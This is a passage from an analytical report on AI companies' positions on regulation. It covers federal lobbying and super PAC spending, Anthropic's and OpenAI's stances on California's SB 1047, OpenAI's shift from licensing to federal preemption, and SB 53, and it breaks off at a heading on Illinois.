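A rule can also help a lab that already does what the rule requires. If Anthropic tests its models for a month before release and a competitor doesn't, Anthropic is at a disadvantage that a law requiring the tests of both would remove. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safeguards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic therefore has a commercial motive to support regulation, but a company sincerely worried about an unsafe race would also want rules that apply to everyone, so revenue figures can't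 distinguish the two motives.

### Federal lobbying

US law requires companies to disclose quarterly what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The totals below are in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | – | – | 26.29 | about 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | – | – | 13.10 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | – | – | 9.36 | about 5.6 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | under 3.6 | 3.6 |
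| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | – | 2.2 |
| X | – | – | – | 0.19 (January–March) |

The 2025 totals for the three largest companies come from Bloomberg, as cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The 2026 figures are the sum of first-quarter figures relayed by Tech Oversight and second-quarter figures from Issue One, a political reform group. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from PowerMap (2026) and are less reliable. The table omits PowerMap's 2024 totals for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, which are almost certainly wrong because they are identical to Bloomberg's 2025 totals. The upper limit for Anthropic's 2025 spending is based on Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), which reported that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. X, Musk's social network, is now part of the same business as xAI.

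Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and trade, so its lead in lobbying spending is weak evidence of how much it lobbies on AI. The trend at the two younger labs is more informative. In 2023 each spent about what one experienced lobbyist might cost, and by mid-2026 each was spending over $1 million a quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues.

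Anthropic's lobbying has still grown far more slowly than its business. In the first half of 2026, the company spent about $1 on lobbying for every $4,600 of revenue. Federal disclosures also exclude lobbying in the states, whose legislators wrote the existing safety laws, and spending on advertising and elections.

### Election money

Leading the Future was the largest AI group in the 2026 elections. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, described its launch in August 2025 as a network of super PACs with more than $100 million in commitments. Its founders copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had helped unseat a hostile senator in 2024. Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Democratic politicians, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, run it. They promised to support friendly candidates in both parties and to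 fight a "patchwork of regulation".

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, is the biggest known donor. The firm and its two founders have together given $50 million. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the couple had pledged $50 million in total but backed out of the second half. Smaller supporters include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity. By October the group was spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

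Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in 2026 and narrowly lost his primary. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, estimated that Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, while groups that favour safety rules spent more than $19 million supporting him. The industry's side won despite spending less than half as much, so it's hard to credit the result to money alone.

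Meta and Anthropic have spent company money on politics, so their intentions are easier to infer. In 2025 Meta set up one super PAC for California races and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state races elsewhere. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes federal preemption. That is about eleven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

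Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its political positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment over government contracts or staff visas, but that it expected to keep backing political groups. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic was already in court over a Pentagon decision to label it a supply chain risk.

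Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC whose organisers formed it partly to counter Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has funded. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of the total and told WIRED that years of safety research could go to waste without rules to hold companies accountable. By the end of June, Guardrails Alliance had raised only about $742,000, compared with Leading the Future's $75.8 million. Like Brockman's donations, the employees' gifts are limited evidence of OpenAI's position, because the donors don't speak for the company.

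### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

On 1 June 2026, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate, and that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. It also said that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group represented its views. Staff had pressed for such a statement at a tense meeting in May with Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, and several welcomed this one.

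Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* challenged the denial on two grounds. The first was text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit in the Leading the Future network that does not have to name its donors. In May Leamer wrote that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later how the network divided its work, he said that the "corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Vlasto and Moffatt. The second was Lehane's involvement. He had advised on creating the network, and people in AI policy circles believed that he had picked Vlasto to help lead it, which neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied when Transformer asked.

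Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made every decision. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and that Lehane "was consulted" at the start but was not currently involved. Lehane had already told another outlet that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

OpenAI has the better case about the money. Super PACs must name their donors, and Federal Election Commission records list the Brockmans as individuals. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" to mean Brockman. His messages also fit OpenAI's reply, since the Brockmans fund Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI. But nobody outside the nonprofit can check this.

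OpenAI wrote in its post that it did not direct the group, but left out that its own head of policy, Lehane, had helped set it up. The post may have been accurate about the relationship at the time, but an employee who relied on it to explain that relationship to a congressional aide would have given a misleading account.

When Leading the Future launched, its policies were close to those of OpenAI, which had asked the White House for federal preemption five months earlier. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, and Build American AI did the same once the bill had passed. Leading the Future also endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against its co-author. Transformer noted that the group's positions had followed OpenAI's but did not claim that OpenAI had ordered this. Andreessen Horowitz, whose contribution was twice the Brockmans', was still hostile to state laws,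 so the group may have been trying to satisfy both donors.

By October Leading the Future was backing candidates who favoured preemption or opposed "heavy-handed" rules, while OpenAI was asking for mandatory federal ones. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argued that these positions conflict less than they appear to because both let the industry keep control over how the rules are written. That is plausible for the single national standard that OpenAI and the group both wanted, but it doesn't explain why the group would support candidates likely to vote against the binding rules OpenAI said it wanted. By August 2026, the group's positions were therefore no longer a fair guide to what OpenAI wanted, as they had been a year earlier. The Brockmans' reported decision to withhold the other $25 million is consistent with this divergence, but Brockman's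 spokesperson declined to discuss his donations.

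## Why did the labs split over California's SB 1047?

After mostly answering senators' broad questions about AI in 2023, the labs had a specific bill to respond to in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California on 7 February, according to DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024). Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

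OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Google and Meta objected to it, and Musk supported it. Anthropic refused to support the bill in July, but after amendments it decided in August that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

### What the bill required

The bill changed a good deal in the legislature, so it matters which version a lab was responding to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the 20 March version, which covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform as well as such a model on common benchmarks. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability". This meant the ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as a biological weapon attack that killed many people or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.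 A developer that could rule this out had to certify it under penalty of perjury, which meant swearing to a prediction about a model that did not exist yet. Honest mistakes were excused if the developer reported them promptly and stopped using the model.

Developers that could not give the certificate would have to write a safety and security protocol describing how they would test the model and guard against its misuse. They would also have to be able to shut the model down, and they could not train or release it while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates, issue safety standards and advise the attorney general on violations. But developers would not need the division's permission to train or release a model, so the bill was milder than Altman's proposal to the Senate the year before, which called for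 a licensing agency.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the sworn forecast and gave every developer of a covered model the same duties. A covered model now had to cost more than $100 million to train as well as use more than 10²⁶ operations, which would spare most startups. Its developer had to publish a redacted safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled, which excluded copies that outsiders had downloaded. The developer also had to assess the model before release, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which covered roughly the same disasters as before. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

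A central dispute was how the state could enforce these duties. Under the final text, the attorney general could collect the bill's largest fines only if a violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If a lab released a covered model without running the tests in its own protocol and caused neither, the attorney general could still ask a court to order it to comply. The largest fines were up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. A lab that had spent $200 million on computing therefore risked up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

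The final text omitted the Frontier Model Division. The state's existing Government Operations Agency would instead update the computing threshold, publish safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve what the agency wrote.

### Anthropic's letter of July 2024

Anthropic (2024) set out its first position on 23 July, in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The letter fell into the legislature's "support if amended" category, though parts of it were closer to opposition. Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to if the committee made every change on its list. It did not commit to a position if the committee made only some of them.

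Anthropic agreed with what it called the bill's safety core, that frontier developers should have a plan for catastrophic risks, be honest with the public about how it works, and have an incentive to make it effective. It objected to the state deciding what the plan should contain and punishing companies before anything had gone wrong. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety plan it had adopted less than a year earlier. Its leaders had spent months drafting that policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that if the field had no settled practices, an agency with no experience building frontier models could easily enforce the wrong ones.

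Anthropic proposed deterrence as the alternative. Each company would write and publish its own safety protocol, and the state would step in before a catastrophe only if a company had no protocol, ignored it, lied about it, or was about to cause one. If a flaw in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if a customer had carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that an AI developer differs from a laptop manufacturer, which courts don't hold liable when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack. The manufacturer could not have prevented the attack, but a developer can train its model to refuse to help.

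Deterrence works less well on a company that does not expect to survive the catastrophe or be able to pay for it. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting sceptics ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril", but most of the harm would fall on other people. Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophes would help only if the state recognised the danger in advance.

The letter was also a retreat from Amodei's US Senate testimony a year earlier, when he wanted new models to pass outside tests before the public could use them. Now Anthropic wanted each company to choose its own tests. In Anthropic's defence, a state agency lacks the national-security experts Amodei had in mind in 2023. But the reason Anthropic gave in the letter, that nobody yet knew the best practices, had been at least as true when he testified.

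Anthropic listed six main changes and nine minor ones. The table puts them beside the bill that the legislature passed.

| Change requested | Anthropic's reason | In the bill as passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit early enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | The field had no settled practices, so the state might enforce bad ones | Partly: the largest fines needed harm or imminent danger, but court orders did not |
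| Count the protocol's quality when judging, after a catastrophe, whether the developer took reasonable care | Rewards companies for protocols that work | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division; let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold | Broad, vague powers and no experience of building models | Partly: the agency and a new board took over some of its powers |
| Drop the rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Unrelated to catastrophe; might distort markets | Yes |
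| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Duplicated federal requirements | No |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Broader wording might encourage leaks of company secrets | No |
| Ask for less precise and reproducible test plans | Methods were still changing, and training takes months | At most partly: records had to let outsiders replicate tests, where reasonably possible |
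| Remove wording that might bar outsiders from testing an untested model | A possible catch-22 | Apparently: the limits on use exempted "reasonable evaluation" |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Not essential to the bill's aims | Yes |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and drop its catch-all clause | Defence is a federal matter; the clause was vague | No, though federal contracts could override some duties |
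| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with the division | Follows from abolishing the division | Mostly: the attorney general also got a copy |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Might reach thousands of firms, even food vendors | No |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Clearer, and spares smaller companies | Partly: $10 million plus a computing threshold |
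| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage of a few copies | Deletion destroys an asset that took great effort to build | Partly: the text no longer named deletion, but did not add the substitute |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report incidents | A short deadline distracts the people handling the incident | No |

By this count, five of Anthropic's requests succeeded entirely or nearly, five succeeded in part and five failed. Anthropic got part of what it wanted on the two changes it cared about most, limiting early enforcement and eliminating the new agency.

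Anthropic's request about whistleblowers is the hardest to defend. The Assembly's privacy committee had recommended wider protections in June, according to LAist, soon after workers at OpenAI and Google published a letter on the subject. Anthropic's wording would have protected employees who reported that their company had broken its protocol or lied about it. Employees who thought the protocol itself was dangerously weak would have had to rely on existing law, which Anthropic said it did not want to limit. Anthropic also wanted each company to write its own protocol, so the state would have needed to hear about weak ones.

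### Anthropic's letter of August 2024

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote again, this time in a letter to Newsom signed by Amodei. The Appropriations Committee had approved an amended bill the week before, and Amodei placed it about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had asked for. He now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain.

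Amodei saw three benefits in the bill. Companies would have to adopt safety protocols and be honest about them. At the time, some had no protocol, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about test results. Linking a company's liability to its protocol would push it to prevent misuse by its customers. And developers would have a reason to spend money on the science of reducing risk as well as on making models more powerful. He thought companies like Anthropic could afford to comply, and that the bill would largely exempt smaller ones.

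Amodei's main remaining objection concerned the audits. The Government Operations Agency could only advise companies on what their protocols should contain, but it could write binding rules for the auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including the vague duty to take reasonable care. He thought the wording could therefore allow the agency's advice to become compulsory in practice, though he did not expect this. He also disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and he repeated three July complaints that legislators had not addressed, about checks on cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower clause.

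Amodei thought serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. He wrote that the federal government might, in theory, handle such dangers best, but he worried that Congress would not act in time. He also thought more prescriptive rules could make sense once the field had matured, perhaps in two or three years. His objection to detailed rules was therefore about timing, while OpenAI's, sent the same day, was about which government should write them.

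In his August letter, Amodei laid out the bill's pros and cons to help Newsom decide, but did not ask him to sign it. He then gave general advice on regulation that would apply whether or not the bill became law.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, copied to Newsom (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that he supported the aim of deploying frontier systems safely but that only the federal government should regulate them.

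His strongest argument was that states would weaken everyone's efforts if they tried to hire the few specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the bill dealt with. Those specialists work mostly for federal agencies. He also argued that a single federal framework would help the United States compete with China, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He warned that the bill might drive engineers out of California, and cited members of the state's congressional delegation who opposed it. He thought states could still legislate on narrower matters, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and could help build data centres and power plants.

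Amodei had partly conceded the point about expertise. But the bill already required California's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with those of the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that was working with the labs on testing. It also did not apply where federal law preempted it, so it would not have blocked the federal framework Kwon wanted.

Kwon's letter also did not identify a federal rule that could replace the bill. He mentioned the voluntary commitments of 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, and three bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, the bills would give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen researchers' access to computing and improve AI education. None of them would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after the November elections,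 so leaving the matter to Congress meant having no binding rule for some time.

The letter states OpenAI's position much less precisely than Anthropic's two letters state theirs. Kwon proposed no amendments, so it is impossible to say which clauses OpenAI could have accepted as federal rules.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cited an Assembly analysis that listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". Google and Anthropic both asked for changes, but Google would oppose the bill without them, while Anthropic would only withhold support.

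Meta's main worry was about open models. According to the June newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly by making them liable for scenarios they could not prevent. He argued that this would hurt small businesses that depended on those models.

The bill's text partly supported this complaint. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the bill would still have required the developer to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause a catastrophe. Meta could meet that duty only by deciding before release whether a model would be safe no matter who used or modified it. Wiener might well have replied that the bill was meant to require that decision. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that by mid-August Meta thought the bill would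 be hard to fix.

Microsoft's position is unclear. Transformer listed it among the companies that either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade groups that did, so Microsoft may not have opposed the bill in its own name.

Musk supported the bill, writing on X in late August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. As in 2023, he was speaking for himself, and he did not discuss particular clauses. He was suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed disagreeing with the company, but the bill would also have applied to xAI once it trained a large enough model.

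These positions fit poorly with the theory that large labs want regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals. SB 1047 exempted nearly all of the large labs' smaller competitors, and OpenAI, Google and Meta still resisted it.

### Did OpenAI oppose the regulation it had asked for?

On 22 August, two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), told Newsom and the leaders of the legislature in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on its policy staff. Both said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely.

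They answered Kwon's letter almost point by point. They argued that the federal proposals he praised did not protect whistleblowers or prevent a dangerous release, and that Congress could override California later if it passed a law. They also said companies could not escape the bill by moving, because it would apply to anyone doing business in the state, and that OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul already covered most of what the bill required.

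An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter. OpenAI was therefore saying that it did want regulation, but from the federal government.

Saunders and Kokotajlo were largely right about the content of the rules. The bill contained the outside audits that Altman had asked the Senate for and a weaker version of his safety standards, and it required no licence. OpenAI in effect opposed a milder form of its own proposal. The pair's point about the voluntary commitments is weaker, because those promises had never committed OpenAI to support a law enforcing them.

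OpenAI had a reasonable reply about the level of government, since the agency Altman proposed would have been federal and he never asked California for one. But he had not asked the Senate to keep the states out either. That demand appears in Kwon's letter, about seven months before OpenAI asked the White House for preemption. OpenAI may have cared whether the rules were state or federal, or it may have used that as a respectable reason to resist them. Its response to a federal bill with the same contents would have shown which, but Congress did not bring one to a vote in 2024.

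### How should one read Anthropic's stance?

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's judgement of the bill changed because the bill did. Anthropic had set out its objections and reasons in advance, and it got about half of what it wanted. Amodei's later account in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) supports this. He wrote that he had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 and that his two letters were attempts to wrestle with a dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become very dangerous, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so laws written too early could create pointless work and miss the real risks. He said Anthropic had seen this in its own voluntary policies, where requirements of little value could take 95% of the compliance effort. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

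This is close to the reasoning in the July 2024 letter, so he did not invent it afterwards. But the essay makes Anthropic's position at the time look more consistent than it was. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had concluded that transparency was the right approach for that period. In August 2024, however, he had told Newsom that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval, and he had listed stronger incentives, such as liability, as essential. The following year, Anthropic backed SB 53, a transparency law.

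Critics thought Anthropic had negotiated a weaker bill. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that the August amendments upset some experts, who thought they weakened the bill, and that Wiener acknowledged making changes in response to Anthropic and others in the industry. Saunders and Kokotajlo preferred Anthropic's conduct to OpenAI's but disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested.

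Amendments weakened the bill's penalties. Under the final text, a lab that published no protocol could face a court order, but it could be fined based on its training costs only if harm or imminent danger followed. Anthropic was not solely responsible for this change, because its own proposal had kept missing protocols among the few violations the state could punish before any harm or imminent danger. Some provisions became stricter over the summer. In June the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed outside audits from 2028, but the final bill required them from 2026.

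It is unclear whether the bargaining helped the bill pass, because the committee might have stopped a tougher version or passed it anyway. Amodei thought that much of the opposition came from unnecessary burdens in the bill, and that its supporters realised this very late. But the amendments did not win over the industry's trade groups. CCIA (2024) and its allies wrote on 23 August that the changes had failed to address "the vast majority of the bill's core concerns", and objected to the liability that developers would still face.

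A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic gained a reputation for responsibility while giving up little. It already had a safety protocol and had told Wicks that following it was a reasonable burden, so the bill would have required more of rivals that had none. The reasonable care clause also suited Anthropic, because a court would have considered how a developer's protocol compared with its competitors', which would favour a lab that had worked hard on its own. And because Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill, Anthropic could get credit for supporting it without fully endorsing it.

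But the bill would not have been cheap for Anthropic. The company would have shared liability for catastrophes that its customers caused, and no lab can reliably estimate what that would cost. Anthropic had asked for this liability in July, when it could have asked legislators to drop it. It also broke publicly with the other big labs while, according to the Los Angeles Times, eight California Democrats in the US House were urging Newsom to veto the bill. If Anthropic had only wanted credit, it could have praised the idea of regulation without getting involved in the details.

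Anthropic's position probably reflected both sincere judgment and bargaining. Its leaders could believe that early enforcement was a mistake and also benefit from having less of it. Anthropic came round to a bill with audits and court orders it disliked, which is evidence that it was sincere. Its reluctance to ask the governor to sign the bill is slight evidence against this, since a company that really expected serious misuse within one to three years had reason to push harder.

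### The veto

Senator Scott Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15. The Senate approved the final text by 29 to 9, and Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security." He also complained that large systems would face strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone had deployed them in high-risk settings or given them sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

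One of these objections implies that the bill covered too little, and the other that it covered too much. Neither closely matched the labs' arguments. Amodei had treated the focus on expensive models as a strength because it spared small developers, and extending the rules to smaller models would have hurt the startups that Meta said it was worried about. The objection about use also fits some dangers better than others. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous because of what it can do, even if its developer released it as a general chatbot.

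Newsom's veto gave OpenAI the result it wanted, but he rejected its central argument. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national-security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, and promised to work with the legislature on another attempt.

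## How did OpenAI move from licensing to federal preemption?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised to work with the legislature on another bill, so OpenAI still faced the prospect of new state laws. Federal policy changed first, when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Three days later he ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan, and the White House science office asked the public what it should include.

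### The March 2025 filing

OpenAI responded on 13 March with a 15-page submission signed by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025). Preemption came first, ahead of chip exports, copyright, data centres and government purchasing. OpenAI proposed a "voluntary partnership" between AI companies and the federal government, run by the Commerce Department, perhaps through a remade US AI Safety Institute. Companies would have a single "front door" to the agencies concerned with national security and competitiveness.

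A lab that joined would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities, and could test its models on secure federal premises. In return it would get classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese espionage, an easier path to government contracts, and protection for the information it shared. It would also get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane cited SB 1047 as an example of these regulations.

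Lehane's proposal would have freed participating labs from the state duties without imposing binding federal ones. He described the cooperation as "purely voluntary and optional". The government would coordinate technical standards for evaluating and safeguarding frontier models, but he did not ask Congress to make them mandatory. He named no required tests or publications and no penalties. If California had enacted SB 1047, a lab in the partnership could have ignored the bill's yearly audit, and no federal official would have been responsible for requiring another.

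The government might still have gained some leverage, since Lehane proposed the protection only for "participating companies". A lab that refused to cooperate with the Commerce Department would have remained subject to state law. But he did not explain what participation required, so a lab might have been able to join, share very little and keep its protection. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress, so the White House alone could not have granted this part of the request.

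In the submission, Lehane also repeated a principle from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, published in January, that developers should have freedom in exchange for following clear safety standards and "being held accountable when they don't". He proposed no way of holding them accountable, except possibly the loss of the partnership's benefits.

### Altman's return to the Senate

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he asked for neither licensing nor preemption, and wrote mostly about what AI could do for people and how much infrastructure it would need. As in 2023, he gave his views on regulation in response to questions.

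The committee's chairman, Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained that states were copying the EU. He cited SB 1047, which he wrongly described as "overwhelmingly defeated". According to a lightly edited transcript from Tech Policy Press, Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He said AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and that restricting any of them could let foreign products win. He talked about rules on training data and obstacles to building infrastructure, but hardly mentioned the burden of having a model approved before release.

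Cruz's question was loaded, and few witnesses would tell a chairman they favoured something heavy-handed. Sen. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval either, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman said. He added that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned more about how the world works. He also agreed with Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that rules should depend on risk. Critics who quote only the word "disastrous" therefore make him sound more hostile to regulation than he was.

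Cruz's description fit the licensing agency that Altman had proposed to the Senate two years earlier better than it fit the EU's rules, so Altman's answer can't be explained away as a criticism of Europe. The EU's rules for general-purpose models require developers to test and document their work, but not to get government approval before release. Neither Altman nor any senator brought up his earlier proposal.

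The table compares Altman's 2023 proposals with what OpenAI wanted in the filing and at the second hearing.

| Subject | May 2023 | March–May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to release | A federal agency would license models above a threshold and could revoke licences | No approval before release; voluntary cooperation with the Commerce Department |
| Safety standards | The government would set them, including tests that a model must pass | Industry would work them out first, and a government body could then adopt them |
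| Outside experts | Independent audits of compliance | Outside testing as part of a lab's own process |
| Which models | Those above a threshold of computing power or, preferably, capability | No threshold |
| State laws | No request | One "light touch" federal framework; preemption for labs that cooperate |
| Liability | Clearer laws would be welcome | Liability protections for labs that cooperate |

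OpenAI's position on outside testing changed least. Altman told Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that external testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process and had found problems its own staff missed. But Hickenlooper had asked only about voluntary evaluations, so Altman did not have to say whether they should be compulsory. He told Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, that the industry did not need NIST to set standards, though it "can be helpful". The three other witnesses all said the industry did need NIST to set them.

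Altman was also vague about preemption. Sen. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked what a patchwork of state rules would do to American competitiveness. Altman said it would be "quite bad" and that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of regulation. At the end, Cruz asked every witness whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on state regulation or some other form of preemption. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant but thought that one light federal approach "sounds great". He supported preemption in principle but did not endorse the ten-year moratorium that the Senate struck down that July.

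In 2023 Altman told Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI, which might be a long way off. Two years later he wrote in his statement that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By his earlier reasoning, the period for which he had wanted licences was now close, which makes the change in position harder to justify.

### The letter to Newsom and SB 53

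California acted without waiting for Congress. After his veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced their final report in June, revised in response to public comments on a March draft. Meanwhile, the legislature was working on SB 53, the transparency bill that would succeed SB 1047.

On 11 August, Lehane (2025) proposed in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can use to show they meet the AI Act. A safety agreement with a federal agency would also qualify. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, and it had agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models. Under the proposal, OpenAI would therefore have complied with California's law, which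 had not yet passed, without taking on new duties.

Lehane did not mention SB 53 by name. He warned Newsom against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) blamed that law for making housing much harder to build in the state. Lehane also wanted smaller developers to be exempt.

The two routes differ considerably in strength. The EU code interprets a binding law, and the EU can fine companies that break that law up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. A company that sells in Europe has to comply anyway, so filing similar documents in California might add little. But California would have no say in enforcement, so it could not act on a violation that the EU ignored. The code also requires companies to publish less than SB 53 does, so Californians might never see documents that the bill would have made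 public.

The federal route was much weaker. Agreements with CAISI were voluntary, labs could leave them, and CAISI had no power to stop a release. Lehane was asking the state to treat a voluntary federal agreement as full compliance with state law.

OpenAI's use of the European code was also awkward. In March Lehane had listed state laws "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI" among the burdens that gave China an advantage, and in May Altman had agreed that following the EU would be disastrous. By August OpenAI was offering adherence to EU rules as evidence of safety. OpenAI could fairly answer that the code does not require prior approval and that the company had never objected to following a single standard. But these points suggest that it objected less to what the European rules require than to meeting several versions of them.

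Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, giving OpenAI a small part of what Lehane had wanted. The law lets the state accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own, but signing the European code does not exempt a developer from any of the law's requirements. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the law as a path to "harmonization with the federal government". This overstated the harmonization, because the law's publication duties apply to OpenAI whatever it has agreed with CAISI.

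In October Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group that had backed SB 53, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed him in August for his private communications with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate critics. Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for it. That is a legitimate question in a lawsuit and could explain a request for financial records, but it explains less well why OpenAI needed Calvin's correspondence with legislators. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

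### A liability shield in Illinois

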